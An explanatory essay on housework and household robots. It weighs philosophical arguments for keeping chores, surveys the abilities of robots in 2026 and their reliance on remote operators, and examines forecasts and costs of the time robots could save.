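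Parents often give children chores to teach them responsibility. White and colleagues followed almost 10,000 American children in a study published in 2019 and found that those who did chores more often in kindergarten thought better of their own abilities in third grade. Families whose young children do chores more often probably differ from other families in many other ways, so the chores may not be the cause.

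Experiments with children have had mixed results and mostly concern making things. In *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect*, British and Indian children valued a toy monster they had built above an identical one they hadn't, whether they built it alone or with others. But in *Self-crafting vegetable snacks* (Raghoebar, van Kleef and de Vet, 2017), 86 children aged four to six made a peacock out of either vegetables or other objects, and those who used vegetables neither liked vegetables more afterwards nor ate more of them. Children probably learn to cook by cooking, but they could learn from two dinners a week and leave the rest to a machine.

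### What philosophers have made of housework

Albert Borgmann, an American philosopher of technology, gives the fullest case for keeping some chores in *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984). He calls something a device if it supplies a good while hiding how it does so and asking almost nothing of the user. Central heating is a device. A wood stove also supplies warmth, but someone has to cut the wood and keep the fire going, and the family gathers where the heat is. Borgmann contrasts devices with focal practices, which are skilled activities that people commit to regularly and that bring them into contact with each other and their surroundings. One of his main examples is preparing and sharing a meal at home.

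A household robot that worked perfectly would be close to an ideal device in Borgmann's sense. For him, the loss would be in how people engage with the world, which a happiness survey could easily miss. He accepts devices where they make room for focal practices, however, so he could welcome a robot that scrubs the pans while the family stays at the table, but not one that cooks dinner every night. The argument is fairly convincing for cooking, but scrubbing a toilet brings nobody together, so it is hard to see how the argument could apply there.

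Hannah Arendt, in *The Human Condition* (1958), distinguishes work, which makes lasting things such as tables, from labour, which keeps people alive but leaves nothing behind, because people eat the bread and dirty the floor again. She thought cleaning was painful mainly because it never stops. But she also saw a kind of happiness in the cycle of effort and rest, and thought people lose it if they never have to exert themselves. She worried that automation would free people from labour after they had forgotten the higher activities that make such freedom worth having. Her worry is a weak reason to keep chores, though a good one to care about what people do instead.

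The repetition of housework troubled Simone de Beauvoir too, but she was more concerned with who had to do it. In *The Second Sex* (first published in 1949; English edition 2011), she argues that domestic labour confines women to immanence, her term for activity that only maintains life as it is. Its opposite is transcendence, in which a person pursues projects of their own. A passage reprinted in Macmillan's *Evaluating the Evidence 29.2* compares housework to the torment of Sisyphus, who had to push a boulder uphill forever. Yet de Beauvoir understood why a wife might hold on to her chores. Housework is how she makes the home hers, so even a wife with servants insists on doing some of it or at least on supervising and criticizing them. An owner who refolds the towels after a robot has folded them may have a similar motive. But de Beauvoir argues that housework gives the wife only some social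 standing and doesn't affirm her as an individual. *The Sisyphean Torture of Housework* (Veltman, 2004) uses the distinction between immanence and transcendence to criticize marriages in which wives do a second shift of housework after their paid jobs.

The American philosopher and activist Angela Davis wanted most housework to disappear from private homes. In *Women, Race and Class* (1981), she argues that sharing chores equally with men would be fairer but would leave the work just as oppressive. She proposed that trained, well-paid teams go from home to home with advanced cleaning machines, with public subsidies so that working-class families could afford them. She thought capitalism was an obstacle because the service would bring little profit. She also opposed the campaign to pay housewives a wage because it would not make the chores less dull, as she said paid domestic workers already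 knew.

A robot in every home would meet only part of what Davis wanted, because it would remove much of the labour but each household would still have to buy the machine and be responsible for its own housework. Her own proposal has a weakness too, because its teams of workers would spend all day on work she describes as repetitive and uncreative. Good pay, training and better machines would help, but they would not make the work interesting.

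Helen Hester and Nick Srnicek take up a similar cause in *After Work* (2023), extending the usual call by critics of work for fewer hours in paid jobs to the unpaid work of running a home. They want people to have more control over their time, and propose more communal care and better shared facilities. They are wary of relying on household machines, partly because standards of cleanliness have risen along with their use. They object to people having no choice about housework, and people can enjoy cooking or gardening and still share that objection. Davis and de Beauvoir have much the same complaint. Borgmann's view is the hardest to reconcile with theirs, because the wood stove brings the family together partly by giving them no choice about the work.

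### If a robot did every chore perfectly

Suppose a robot can do every chore perfectly and costs nothing, but anyone in the home may still do any chore they like. A woman who enjoys making ravioli can keep making it, and her husband can fold towels if he finds it soothing. Nobody seems to lose anything, because the robot only gives them another option.

Household robots would remove the obligation to do chores, which for most people is the worst part. One full-time housewife told the sociologist Ann Oakley, in an interview that Davis quotes, that she was free to leave the housework but never felt she could, because she thought she ought to do it. But being obliged to do something can also have good effects, and some of them might disappear with the obligation.

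One reason is that people may lose the habit of doing a chore they benefit from once a robot can do it. A man who feels better after washing up may still go straight to the sofa if a robot will do it for him, just as people who enjoy swimming often don't go. He could give the robot Sundays off, but he would have to keep to that rule knowing the robot could do the dishes. If he never washed up again, he might not have valued it much, or he might only have been tired every evening.

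Some chores also have less point when a robot can do them. Nobody would scrub a bath that a robot had just cleaned. Cooking dinner for a tired partner is a less clear case. The cook isn't meeting a need if a robot would have made a good dinner anyway, but choosing to cook might make the dinner more of a gift. People still knit scarves for each other even though shops sell them.

Shared duties are harder to preserve, because one person can't keep them going alone. If a brother and sister take turns with the dishes, each owes the other a turn. Once a robot can do them, the sister can still wash up if she likes, but her brother owes her nothing for it. Their parents could insist that they keep taking turns, but the children would reasonably ask why. Families have other duties to share, though, such as visiting a grandparent, and many would be glad to stop arguing about the dishes.

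The most serious loss may be skill. After ten years without cooking, a person may no longer be able to make a decent meal, and a child who grew up with the robot may never have learned. They could still choose to cook, but that choice would be worth much less to them. Few people regret that they can't use a washboard, but cooking and mending are more valuable skills, especially since a real robot, unlike the one imagined here, could break down or become too expensive.

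These are reasons to keep doing some chores some of the time. They come nowhere near justifying all the time the average American woman spends on cleaning and laundry. A family could keep up its cooking, and even some of its shared duties, by making a few meals a week.

### Who says that chores are worth keeping

People who praise chores can often choose whether to do them. The woman making ravioli on Saturday can order a pizza if she is tired. A factory worker told Oakley that she didn't mind housework because she was out at her job for part of the day, but that she would dislike doing it all day. She also said she was happier at work than at home. Davis cites another study, of over a hundred women near Boston, in which almost twice as many housewives as employed wives were dissatisfied with their lives, even though most of the employed women had ordinary jobs such as waitressing or factory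 work.

Men have generally had more choice than women. In Stratton's British survey, almost half of the men said they never did at least one of the four chores, compared with 6 percent of the women. A man's liking for the chores also influenced how the couple divided their time more than a woman's did, as one would expect if men could more easily skip the chores they disliked. The data are about 25 years old, but women still do most of the cleaning and laundry.

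According to an essay on Big Think, the novelist Honoré de Balzac advised husbands to persuade their wives that domestic service was part of a queen's glory. De Beauvoir asked why men didn't want a share of such devotion if it was so splendid. Her question is a good test of any argument for keeping chores, because it matters a good deal whether the person who calls ironing meditative does the ironing.

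Some people who have little choice about doing chores and say they like them may have talked themselves into it. Others may simply like a tidy kitchen and be good at producing one, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them all. Researchers can't easily tell the two groups apart with a survey. They might be able to by giving people a robot, because everyone could then stop doing the chores and some would carry on.

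Paid cleaners have even less choice about doing chores, and arguments about the value of housework seldom include them. Davis notes that American domestic workers organised for decades for a clear list of tasks, because employers treated them as substitute housewives whose work had no limits. A cleaner may take pride in a spotless bathroom and still be glad to clean fewer. But unlike the couple who employ her, she can't afford to give up the chore unless she can earn the money another way.

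## What household robots can do at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, the best household robots can usually fold shirts, put dishes in the sink and pick clothes up off a bedroom floor. But they fail often enough that companies putting robots into people's homes rely heavily on remote human operators.

### What counts as general-purpose and autonomous

A household robot is general-purpose if it can do various chores with the same body, even in homes its makers have never seen. The owner changes its job by giving it another instruction, and the maker can add abilities through software. A dishwasher works well partly because a person has loaded it. An ordinary robot vacuum moves around the home by itself but can't pick anything up, so somebody has to clear the socks off the floor first. A robot with arms could in principle load the dishwasher and pick up the socks. No robot yet does most of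 a household's chores, so "general-purpose" still describes what makers are aiming for.

A robot does a chore autonomously if software chooses all its movements, from the instruction to the finished result, and nobody tells it the next step. By this definition, a dishwasher is autonomous but a remotely operated humanoid robot is not, even though the humanoid can do more kinds of work.

Companies often use the word "autonomy" more loosely. If a person takes over now and then, a company may report the share of time the robot ran without help as its autonomy. That figure is useful, but it doesn't measure success, since a robot could work by itself all afternoon and fold the shirts badly.

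### How a robot folds a shirt

Many of the newest robots learn chores by imitation. People first steer a pair of robot arms through a job many times while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and movement commands. Engineers then use the recordings to train a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) describes a model of this kind from Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots. The company started with an existing model that links pictures to words, which helps the new model recognise things like sleeves, and added a smaller part that produces the movements.

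Training makes the model more likely to output the movements in the recordings. It maximises the average of log π(a | o, C), where π is the probability the model gives to the movements that came next in the recording (a), given the latest camera images and joint positions (o) and the instruction and any other guidance (C). If operators usually gripped a flat shirt by the shoulders, the model will tend to do the same when the cameras show a flat shirt.

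Many of the recordings contain mistakes, and a model that copied everything would copy those too. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, they set the quality to 5 and the mistakes to none. To test whether the labels helped, they trained eight models to fold laundry, one with labels and one without on each of four sets of human recordings: the best 30 percent, the best 50 percent, the best 80 percent and all of them. Adding worse recordings kept improving the models trained with labels, but could make the models trained without them worse.

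Once trained, the model folds a shirt roughly as follows.

1. One camera faces forward and another sits on each wrist. The model receives their pictures, the positions of the joints and up to six frames per camera from the last few seconds.
2. Software turns the instruction to fold the shirt into a smaller step, such as gripping the left sleeve. It can also generate a picture of how the shirt should look when that step is finished.
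3. The model outputs 50 movement commands, which on most of the company's robots last one second.
4. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new set based on fresh pictures, so it updates its movements two or three times a second.
5. If the sleeve slips out of the gripper, the next pictures show it lying on the table, and the model can try to grip it again.

Planning in short bursts matters because a shirt rarely ends up exactly where the model predicted. A robot that planned the whole fold in advance would keep making the folding motions after losing its grip on the sleeve.

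Some robots also use touch. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) reports that NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, has sensors in its fingers that measure pressure and detect when an object starts to slip. If a grape is about to fall, NEO can support it from below instead of squeezing it harder.

### Why cloth and clutter are difficult

Clothes are harder for robots to handle than plates because they don't keep their shape. Once a robot has located a plate, it can work out where the rim is, but when it picks up a T-shirt by one corner, the rest of the shirt changes shape. In Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University notes that the shirt may also be inside out, one sleeve may be under another garment, and a pair of trousers may be twisted around a towel. He contrasts this with running, where the track is predictable and the finish line doesn't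 move. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record.

Clutter makes even rigid objects hard for a robot to handle. A factory can deliver parts to the same place every time, but a family leaves spoons and shoes in different places. The robot has to find a spoon in a pile of dishes, pick it up by the handle and put it where that family keeps its spoons.

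Robots handle unfamiliar homes much better after training in more homes. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) reports a test of an earlier model in rooms that were new to it. The model did better as engineers added training data from more places, and after about 100 places it came close to a version that had also trained in the test rooms. This suggests that unfamiliar homes are becoming a smaller problem. But the version trained in the test rooms also made mistakes, so training in more homes won't be enough to make the robot reliable.

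A skill also doesn't transfer easily from one robot to another. Fung points out that a robot arm bolted to a table can reach forward without falling over, but a humanoid may have to shift its hips and feet to stay upright. However, in one of the more impressive results in the π0.7 paper, the model folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms without any recordings of those arms folding laundry. Operators of the small arms used for training often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but with the large arms the model gripped the cloth from straight above.

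The model succeeded in folding a shirt 80 percent of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, steering the same arms through this task for the first time, succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. That is a fair comparison between the software and a remote operator, but it doesn't mean the robot folds as well as a person does by hand, because the operators had to work with two heavy arms and simple pincers.

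### How remote operators fill the gaps

Teleoperation, or control by a remote operator, lets a robot do chores it can't yet do on its own. The operator can recognise a twisted sleeve or a child's drawing that should be kept.

Companies use operators in different ways. Tau Robotics, which cleans homes in San Francisco, assigns one to the robot for the whole visit. Weave Robotics, whose robots fold clothes in laundromats and homes, has remote specialists who step in when a fold goes wrong. 1X lets the owner of a NEO book an "Expert" to guide the robot through a chore it doesn't know.

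People can also help a robot by talking to it. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes asking a robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot made a few false starts and completed part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and engineers could then use those instructions to train it to do the task alone. Coaching is less work than steering the robot's arms, but the robot isn't autonomous while a person is choosing its next step.

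The wording of an instruction can greatly affect whether a robot completes a task. In an article republished by BusinessGhana, one of the researchers says that an early air fryer experiment succeeded 5 percent of the time, and that after half an hour spent improving the explanation it succeeded 95 percent of the time. This suggests that the robot had the physical skill for the task, but few people at home would spend half an hour rewording a request to cook a potato.

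Teleoperation also makes demonstrations hard to interpret. Fortune (2024) describes a video Elon Musk posted in which Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, appeared to fold laundry by itself. Observers noticed that a person almost out of the frame was controlling it. Because the robot did fold the shirt, the video was decent evidence of what its arms and hands could do, but no evidence that its software could do the task without a person.

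### Success rates and the need for help

The table shows some of the best evidence for particular chores. Figure, in the row on dishwashing, is another company that makes humanoids.

| Chore | Robot or model | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting dishes in a sink, clearing a bedroom floor | Physical Intelligence, π0.5 | 83% of the separate steps, in unfamiliar rooms | None during the task |
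| Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms | Physical Intelligence, π0.7 | 80% success | None during the task |
| Folding a laundromat's clothes | Weave, with π0.6 | Ran by itself 92% of the time | Remote specialists step in |
| Washing dishes | Figure, Helix 02 | Demonstration in early 2026 | Reportedly none |
| Vacuuming, wiping, scrubbing, tidying | Tau Robotics | On sale by the hour | Operator throughout |

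The 83 percent success rate is an average over separate steps, such as moving one object to its proper place, so a robot may still often fail to finish a whole chore. If a bedroom has ten things on the floor and each has an 83 percent chance of ending up in the right place, the robot will leave one or two behind on average. If the failures are independent, it will clear the whole floor only about 16 percent of the time. That might be good enough for toys, since a parent can pick up the rest, but a robot that dropped one plate in six would be no use for handling dishes.

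The newer model, π0.7, is better. Ai and colleagues report that it often succeeds more than 90 percent of the time at tasks in its training data, such as folding laundry and changing a trash bag. For new tasks, or familiar tasks on a new robot, the rate is between 60 and 80 percent. It also clearly beat the company's earlier models at following a series of instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. Six rooms is a small sample, though, and with so much training data it is hard to define what counts as new. After a long search of that data, the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer.

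The laundromat is the best test outside a laboratory, because the robot had to fold real customers' clothes. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) attributes the 92 percent figure to Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence. At that rate, a person would control the robot for just under five minutes of each hour.

How often a person has to step in matters as much as the total time they spend helping. Suppose a robot takes two hours to fold a load of laundry, runs by itself for 92 percent of that time, and needs help ten times. It then works for an average of about 11 minutes between interruptions. That would be fine for a remote specialist looking after several robots, but an owner couldn't go out, and might prefer to fold the clothes themselves.

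Robots' need for help can fall quickly. Physical Intelligence (2026) reports that Weave found interventions per load halved after the company added recordings from Weave's robots to the model's early training. Repeated missed grasps fell by 42 percent. These gains came from data on the same kind of robot doing the same job, so a robot that has to do twenty chores may need much more data to improve as much.

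There is less evidence about speed. Physical Intelligence measures how many items π0.7 folds successfully per hour, but compares the result with its own earlier models, which π0.7 equals or beats at laundry. This comparison doesn't show whether the robot is faster than a person. Slow folding may not matter much if the robot works while everyone is asleep, but it matters more if an operator has to stay with it.

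Nearly all these numbers come from the companies that make the robots or their software. They are still more informative than videos, because the companies report failures as well as successes. For example, 钟 describes Figure's dishwashing as autonomous and considers 1X clearly behind, but a successful demonstration gives little idea of how many plates the robot would break in a month.

### NEO, the humanoid for sale

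NEO is the best-known attempt to sell a general-purpose robot to ordinary households. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced it in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month for a subscription that would start later. The purchase price equals about 40 months of subscription, and the Americans in the YouGov poll who would spend less than $500 could pay for one month at most.

NEO weighs 66 pounds and can carry 55, so a full laundry basket shouldn't be too heavy for it. Its battery reportedly lasts about four hours. The launch announcement describes the robot folding laundry and tidying shelves, but promises only three abilities from the first day: opening doors for guests, fetching things and turning off the lights. For other chores, the owner may need the remote Expert.

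1X has since made stronger claims, stating in a press release that an AI model now lets NEO "generate and execute actions across countless scenarios". Independent reports describe less impressive abilities.

- The Wall Street Journal tried NEO around the time of its launch. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a $20,000 Home Humanoid* reports that remote operators did most of the chores in that test and that the robot struggled with basic tasks.
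- In July 2026, 1X showed new hands screwing in a light bulb and picking grapes. 钟 cites an interview in Wired which revealed that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely.
- Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, was impressed by the same hands, but thought NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.
- In October 2026, the Russian technology magazine Computerra still described NEO as working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

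Given these reports, a buyer probably couldn't leave NEO alone with a list of chores and find them all done. 1X's claim could still be true, since NEO may do some things by itself and the software may have improved.

It is unclear whether any paying household had received a NEO by early December 2026. Customers reserved 10,000 robots in the first five days. In April, 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) said that some customers would get their robots in 2026 and others later, but that the first robots off the line would go to the company's own staff for development and testing in homes. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* likewise reported that the factory was building robots for internal use and research, and that the first private deliveries should come by the end of the year. The reservations show that many people want such a robot, though each customer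 had to put down only $200. They are not evidence of what the robot can do.

Most other humanoids have gone to places other than homes. Counterpoint Research estimates that companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub, a site that tracks the industry. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. Shipments may overstate how much work the robots do. In Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot estimates that customers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but that only a few thousand were working. Customers had bought most of the others for entertainment.

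### Hiring a robot by the hour

Households in San Francisco may be able to hire a cleaning robot instead of buying one. Tau Robotics opened its cleaning service to the public in late July 2026, at $30 an hour. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reports that its humanoids vacuum, tidy, wipe, scrub, empty the trash and clean up spills. The company also offers deeper cleaning, such as scrubbing grout and cleaning behind kitchen appliances. The listed tasks do not include laundry or cooking.

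The service is very small. Customers need an invitation, sessions last no more than an hour, and the company has eight robots, most of which it uses for development. It plans to expand to the rest of the Bay Area and then to other large cities from 2027.

Tau's chief executive told KTVU that a human operator and AI control each robot jointly, and a trained operator watches the live video for the whole visit. The service shows that a robot with an operator can do paid cleaning in real homes, which is an achievement given how cluttered homes are, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the robot could clean alone. The company hopes to remove the operator eventually, and uses the video from each visit to train its models.

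Customers may not care much whether the robot works on its own or has an operator, as long as the floor ends up clean. But the company needs one operator for every robot at work, so it can't serve more homes at once without more people. It could expand much more easily if one operator could supervise five robots and step in only when one got stuck. The time between interventions is therefore a better sign of progress than the number of chores listed on a company's website.

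### Where the robot can't go

Rules about access and privacy also limit what these robots do. Tau's robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer asks for them when booking, and customers can put other rooms or objects off limits. NEO's owners can set similar no-go zones, and 1X can blur the people its operators see, according to The Robot Report. Owners must also approve an operator before that person takes control.

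These restrictions protect people's privacy but reduce what the robot can do. A robot that can't enter the bedroom can't make the bed or put the clothes away. A customer who keeps Tau's robot out of the bathroom still has to clean the bathroom themselves, which is one of the chores Britons most dislike.

Customers can't use Tau's service without being filmed. The company doesn't blur faces in the video, and it keeps the video indefinitely unless the customer asks for it to be deleted. Even if the video is deleted, the company can't remove the visit's effect on a model it has already trained. It has disabled the microphones, so the operator can speak to people in the home but can't hear them.

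Safety also limits which chores robots can do. 1X gave NEO a soft body and gentle, tendon-driven movements so that it can work near people. An unsupervised robot carrying a pan would also have to avoid a toddler on the kitchen floor, and a 90 percent success rate would be far too low for that. Folding towels is a much safer place to start, because a mistake is unlikely to hurt anyone.

### The whole of the laundry

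Doing the laundry means carrying the basket to the machine, sorting the clothes, choosing a programme, taking the wet clothes out, hanging them up, and later folding or ironing them. In October 2026, Fung wrote in Robohub that no robot system could yet do all this reliably, and that even folding was a challenge when clothes vary in shape, size and material.

A robot must be very reliable at each step to complete a whole chore consistently. Suppose laundry has eight steps, one failure spoils the load, and nobody helps. A robot that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time would complete the chore only 43 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it would complete the chore 92 percent of the time. A robot that can correct its own mistakes would do better, which is why Fung wants researchers to measure recovery and how long a robot can work before someone has to step in.

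Laundry also takes much longer than most tasks in robot tests. The new kitchen tasks that people coached π0.7 through lasted up to five minutes. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a form of memory that lets its models handle tasks longer than ten minutes, but a robot doing laundry would have to remember a wet load while it spent an hour on something else.

Progress since Fung's article has not clearly changed his conclusion. On October 13, the day after Robohub published the article, Physical Intelligence began letting other developers try its latest models on their own robots. More companies may now build robots that fold clothes, and the extra data could improve the models. A household with one of today's folding robots would still have to do the washing, bring the robot the dry clothes and deal with the occasional shirt it couldn't fold.

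## How much time robots could save, for whom, and at what price

Today's household robots save their owners little time, so any estimate of how much robots could save is a forecast. Two teams of British and Japanese researchers, with some members in common, published forecasts in early 2023, before any of today's humanoids went on sale. One team surveyed 65 experts, whose average forecast was a 39 percent saving within ten years. The other estimated that robots could save 50 to 60 percent of the time spent on all unpaid domestic work, over a less clearly defined period. Both forecasts include looking after children and adults as well as chores.

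### What 65 experts predicted

*The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports forecasts collected from 29 AI experts in the UK and 36 in Japan between September 2020 and June 2021. For each of 17 tasks, the experts estimated how much of the time people now spend on it could be automated in five and in ten years. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer alone, then see a summary of everyone's answers and may change their own. Of the 65 experts, 57 changed at least one estimate, but they still disagreed widely. Averaged over all the tasks, individual experts' estimates of the time saved in ten years ranged from 9 to 72 percent.

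The experts thought housework was much easier to automate than care, at 44 percent against 28 percent. Their estimates for individual tasks ranged from 59 percent for grocery shopping to 21 percent for physical childcare, such as washing and dressing a child. The researchers had told them to count any use of AI as automation. An app that reorders milk would qualify, so some of the predicted saving needs no robot. The overall figure of 39 percent is a simple average of the 17 tasks, so mending clothes counts as much as cooking.

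British experts expected larger time savings than Japanese experts, 42 percent compared with 36 percent. British men expected the most, at 46 percent, and Japanese men the least, at 35 percent, while women in both countries expected about 38 percent. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that many Japanese men in expert jobs leave the housework to their wives and so see little demand for automating it. That is possible, but Japanese men and women differed by only about two percentage points, which may not need a special explanation. Nobuko Nagase, one of the researchers, told the University of Oxford that most AI experts in Japan are men, and that their low expectations could mean research on household automation gets too little attention.

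Predictions also varied with the experts' jobs. Those in corporate laboratories and start-ups predicted 35 percent, compared with 40 percent for academics and 42 percent for people on the business side, such as investors. The people closest to building the machines gave the lowest figure, which suggests that 39 percent may be slightly high, but with so few experts this is not strong evidence.

### Scores borrowed from paid jobs

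Hertog and colleagues asked no experts about housework. They took existing estimates of how likely machines are to take over various paid jobs and applied them to similar work at home. Laundry got the scores of launderers and pressers, for example, and cleaning got those of janitors. They then worked out the time left after automation as

time left = time now × (1 − score).

With a score of 0.76, an hour of laundry shrinks to about 14 minutes.

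All the scores build on a 2013 working paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, which became famous for predicting that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk from automation, perhaps within "a decade or two". A group of machine-learning researchers read job descriptions and labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not automatable. An algorithm then extended their judgments to 632 others. Nomura Research Institute did the same with Japanese job descriptions, and the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) used a version that scores each task within a job.

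The table compares these borrowed scores with what Lehdonvirta and colleagues' experts said about the same work at home.

| Task | Experts, 5 years | Experts, 10 years | Frey and Osborne | Nomura | ONS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% | 66% | 83% | 68% |
| Washing dishes | 33% | 47% | 77% | 92% | 69% |
| Cleaning | 34% | 46% | 66% | 99.5% | 68% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% | 80% | 46% | 62% |
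| Laundry | 29% | 43% | 76% | 89% | 66% |
| Gardening | 27% | 40% | 76% | 36% | 49% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% | 52% | 6% | 54% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% | 8% | 0.3% | 56% |

Some of the matches between jobs and chores are odd. Shopping is given the scores of cleaners and maids, and taking a child somewhere is scored partly as taxi driving. Even a close match can be misleading. A hotel laundry washes thousands of identical sheets, so an expensive machine pays off there, but a family washes only a few of each item. Hertog and colleagues accept that this may make scores from paid work too high for homes.

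Another problem is that Hertog and colleagues treat Frey and Osborne's 66 percent for cleaning as the share of cleaning time a household would save, when it is the probability that a machine could do a cleaner's whole job. They argue that the two are roughly equal when averaged over many activities, but the activities are not independent. If robots remain bad at handling clutter, they will be bad at tidying, laundry and washing up, and the real saving could be far below the average. The method could also underestimate the saving, because a machine that can't do the whole job may still do half of it.

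The three sets of scores give similar totals only because their large differences on particular tasks cancel out. For physical childcare, for example, the scores range from almost nothing to more than half.

Much of the gap between the two forecasts comes from differences in the tasks and time spans they cover. The experts' figure is lower partly because five of their 17 tasks are care, and their 44 percent for housework is closer to the other team's range. The experts also forecast only ten years ahead, while Frey and Osborne allowed up to twenty. For chores over the next decade, the experts' forecast is the better guide because they were thinking specifically about homes.

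### How the five-year forecast turned out

The experts' forecasts are for 2026 and 2031, according to Nihon University's *Data and Methods*. The first date has arrived, and the experts had expected that by now machines could save about a third of the time people spend on cleaning and washing dishes, and 31 percent of the time they spend ironing and folding.

This looks too optimistic for physical chores, since a household that wanted to cut its cleaning by a third this year would probably need a remote operator as well as a robot. The American diaries can't settle the question, because people may keep doing by hand what a machine could do. The experts were less optimistic about teaching a child, predicting a saving of 27 percent in five years. That may well have been too low, since they answered before chatbots that can explain fractions were widely available.

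The ten-year forecast could still prove right, or even too cautious, because robots that learn from recordings of human operators have improved quickly since 2025. Hardly anyone had such robots in mind when the experts made the forecast.

### Whether households would use the machines

The share of a chore that machines could do is only an upper limit on the time saved, because some people won't want the machine. *Intergenerational Transfer of Care Work*, a later conference presentation by Fukuda, Hertog and colleagues (2023), multiplied the experts' ten-year figures by the share of people willing to use the technology. If a machine could do 46 percent of an hour's cleaning and a third of people would use it, the average saving would be about nine minutes, compared with 28 if everyone used it.

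The researchers surveyed over 15,000 people in Japan and over 11,000 in the UK about the same 17 tasks. The predicted saving fell to about 14 percent of unpaid work in Japan and 13 percent in the UK. According to Nihon University, the surveys asked interested people whether they would still use the technology at the lowest price the experts expected. The lower figures may therefore also be too high. Ochanomizu University's *Research Project* reports that younger people were more willing to use such technology in the UK than in Japan.

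A separate experiment suggests that few of those who refuse would change their minds if the price were lower. In *Preferences for Domestic AI and Robots in Japan*, Omori, Nagase and Usui (2026) asked 4,951 married people how they would get meals prepared in three imagined situations. They could use a robot, pay a person, ask their spouse or do all the work themselves. The researchers varied the prices, the time each option would save and the family's circumstances.

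Being the cheapest way to get the work done raised the robot's chance of being chosen by only about 15 percentage points, so people were not choosing on cost alone. Omori and colleagues then used a statistical model to simulate a subsidy covering two-thirds of the price. In the simulation, only about 2 percent of people switched to the robot because of the subsidy. Between 22 and 29 percent would have used one anyway, and most of the rest refused at either price.

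The 2 percent figure needs some caution because it comes from a model in which the median man behaves as if the robot cost about two million times its actual price, which is hard to believe. The simulated prices were also already low, at no more than 185 yen (a little over a dollar) for half an hour, so the result doesn't show that a large cut in the price of a $20,000 robot would have no effect. People might also be more willing to accept a robot that cleaned the bathroom than one that cooked. The simpler finding that many people turn down the cheapest option is more convincing, and it means that a robot can fail to sell even when its calculated benefits justify its price.

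### When a robot would pay for itself

A household that does want a robot can work out roughly how much time it must save:

hours needed each month = monthly cost ÷ value of an hour.

NEO's subscription costs $499 a month, and *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reports a minimum term of six months. If the owner values an hour of free time at $20, NEO has to save 499 ÷ 20, or about 25 hours a month, after subtracting time spent supervising it. If giving it instructions and fixing its mistakes takes ten minutes a day, or about five hours a month, it must take over about 30 hours of chores a month.

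Buying the robot lowers the number of hours it must save each month, if it lasts. Spread over five years without interest, the $20,000 price comes to $333 a month, or about 17 hours. A loan at 8 percent would raise that to about 20 hours, and a robot that wore out after three years would have to save 28 hours a month. Electricity adds at most an hour and a half a month, based on the figure of less than a dollar a day in SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*.

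The $20 figure is reasonable for a typical American. The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning #14* uses $19, from a study that varied waiting times and prices for Lyft rides to see what people would pay to save time. The newsletter also notes that older research valued leisure at about half of gross pay. By these two measures, someone who earns $15 to $20 an hour might value an hour of free time at about $10.

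The table also includes a cheaper robot, Weave's Isaac 1, a machine for sorting laundry, making beds and tidying rooms. It costs $7,999 or $449 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026).

| Robot and how the household pays | Hours to save each month, at $10 an hour | At $20 an hour | At $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO, subscription | 50 | 25 | 12 |
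| NEO, bought and used for five years | 33 | 17 | 8 |
| Isaac 1, subscription | 45 | 22 | 11 |
| Isaac 1, bought and used for five years | 13 | 7 | 3 |

Whether a robot could reach these targets depends on how much housework there is. An average American man and woman together spend about 39 hours a month on cleaning, laundry and kitchen clean-up. A robot that took over the share of these chores the experts expect by 2031 would do about 18 of those hours. After five hours of supervising it, the couple would save 13 hours, too few to justify renting or buying NEO if an hour of their time is worth $20.

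If NEO also cooked, it would save another 15 hours at the experts' rate, bringing the net saving to about 28 hours and making even the subscription worthwhile. NEO therefore pays for itself most easily if it takes over a chore that many people enjoy and would rather keep. Isaac 1, if bought outright, needs to save far fewer hours to justify its price, and could do so with laundry and tidying alone if it worked well and needed little attention.

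The newsletter is more optimistic. It estimates that an American household does about 28 hours of chores a week, and concludes that demand is ample and that the robots' limited abilities hold the market back. That is probably right about the robots, but the newsletter infers demand mostly from the value of people's time, and Omori and colleagues' experiment suggests that many people don't decide that way. The newsletter also considers buyers who want their money back within two and a half years. For them, a purchased NEO would have to save 33 hours a month if their time is worth $20 an hour.

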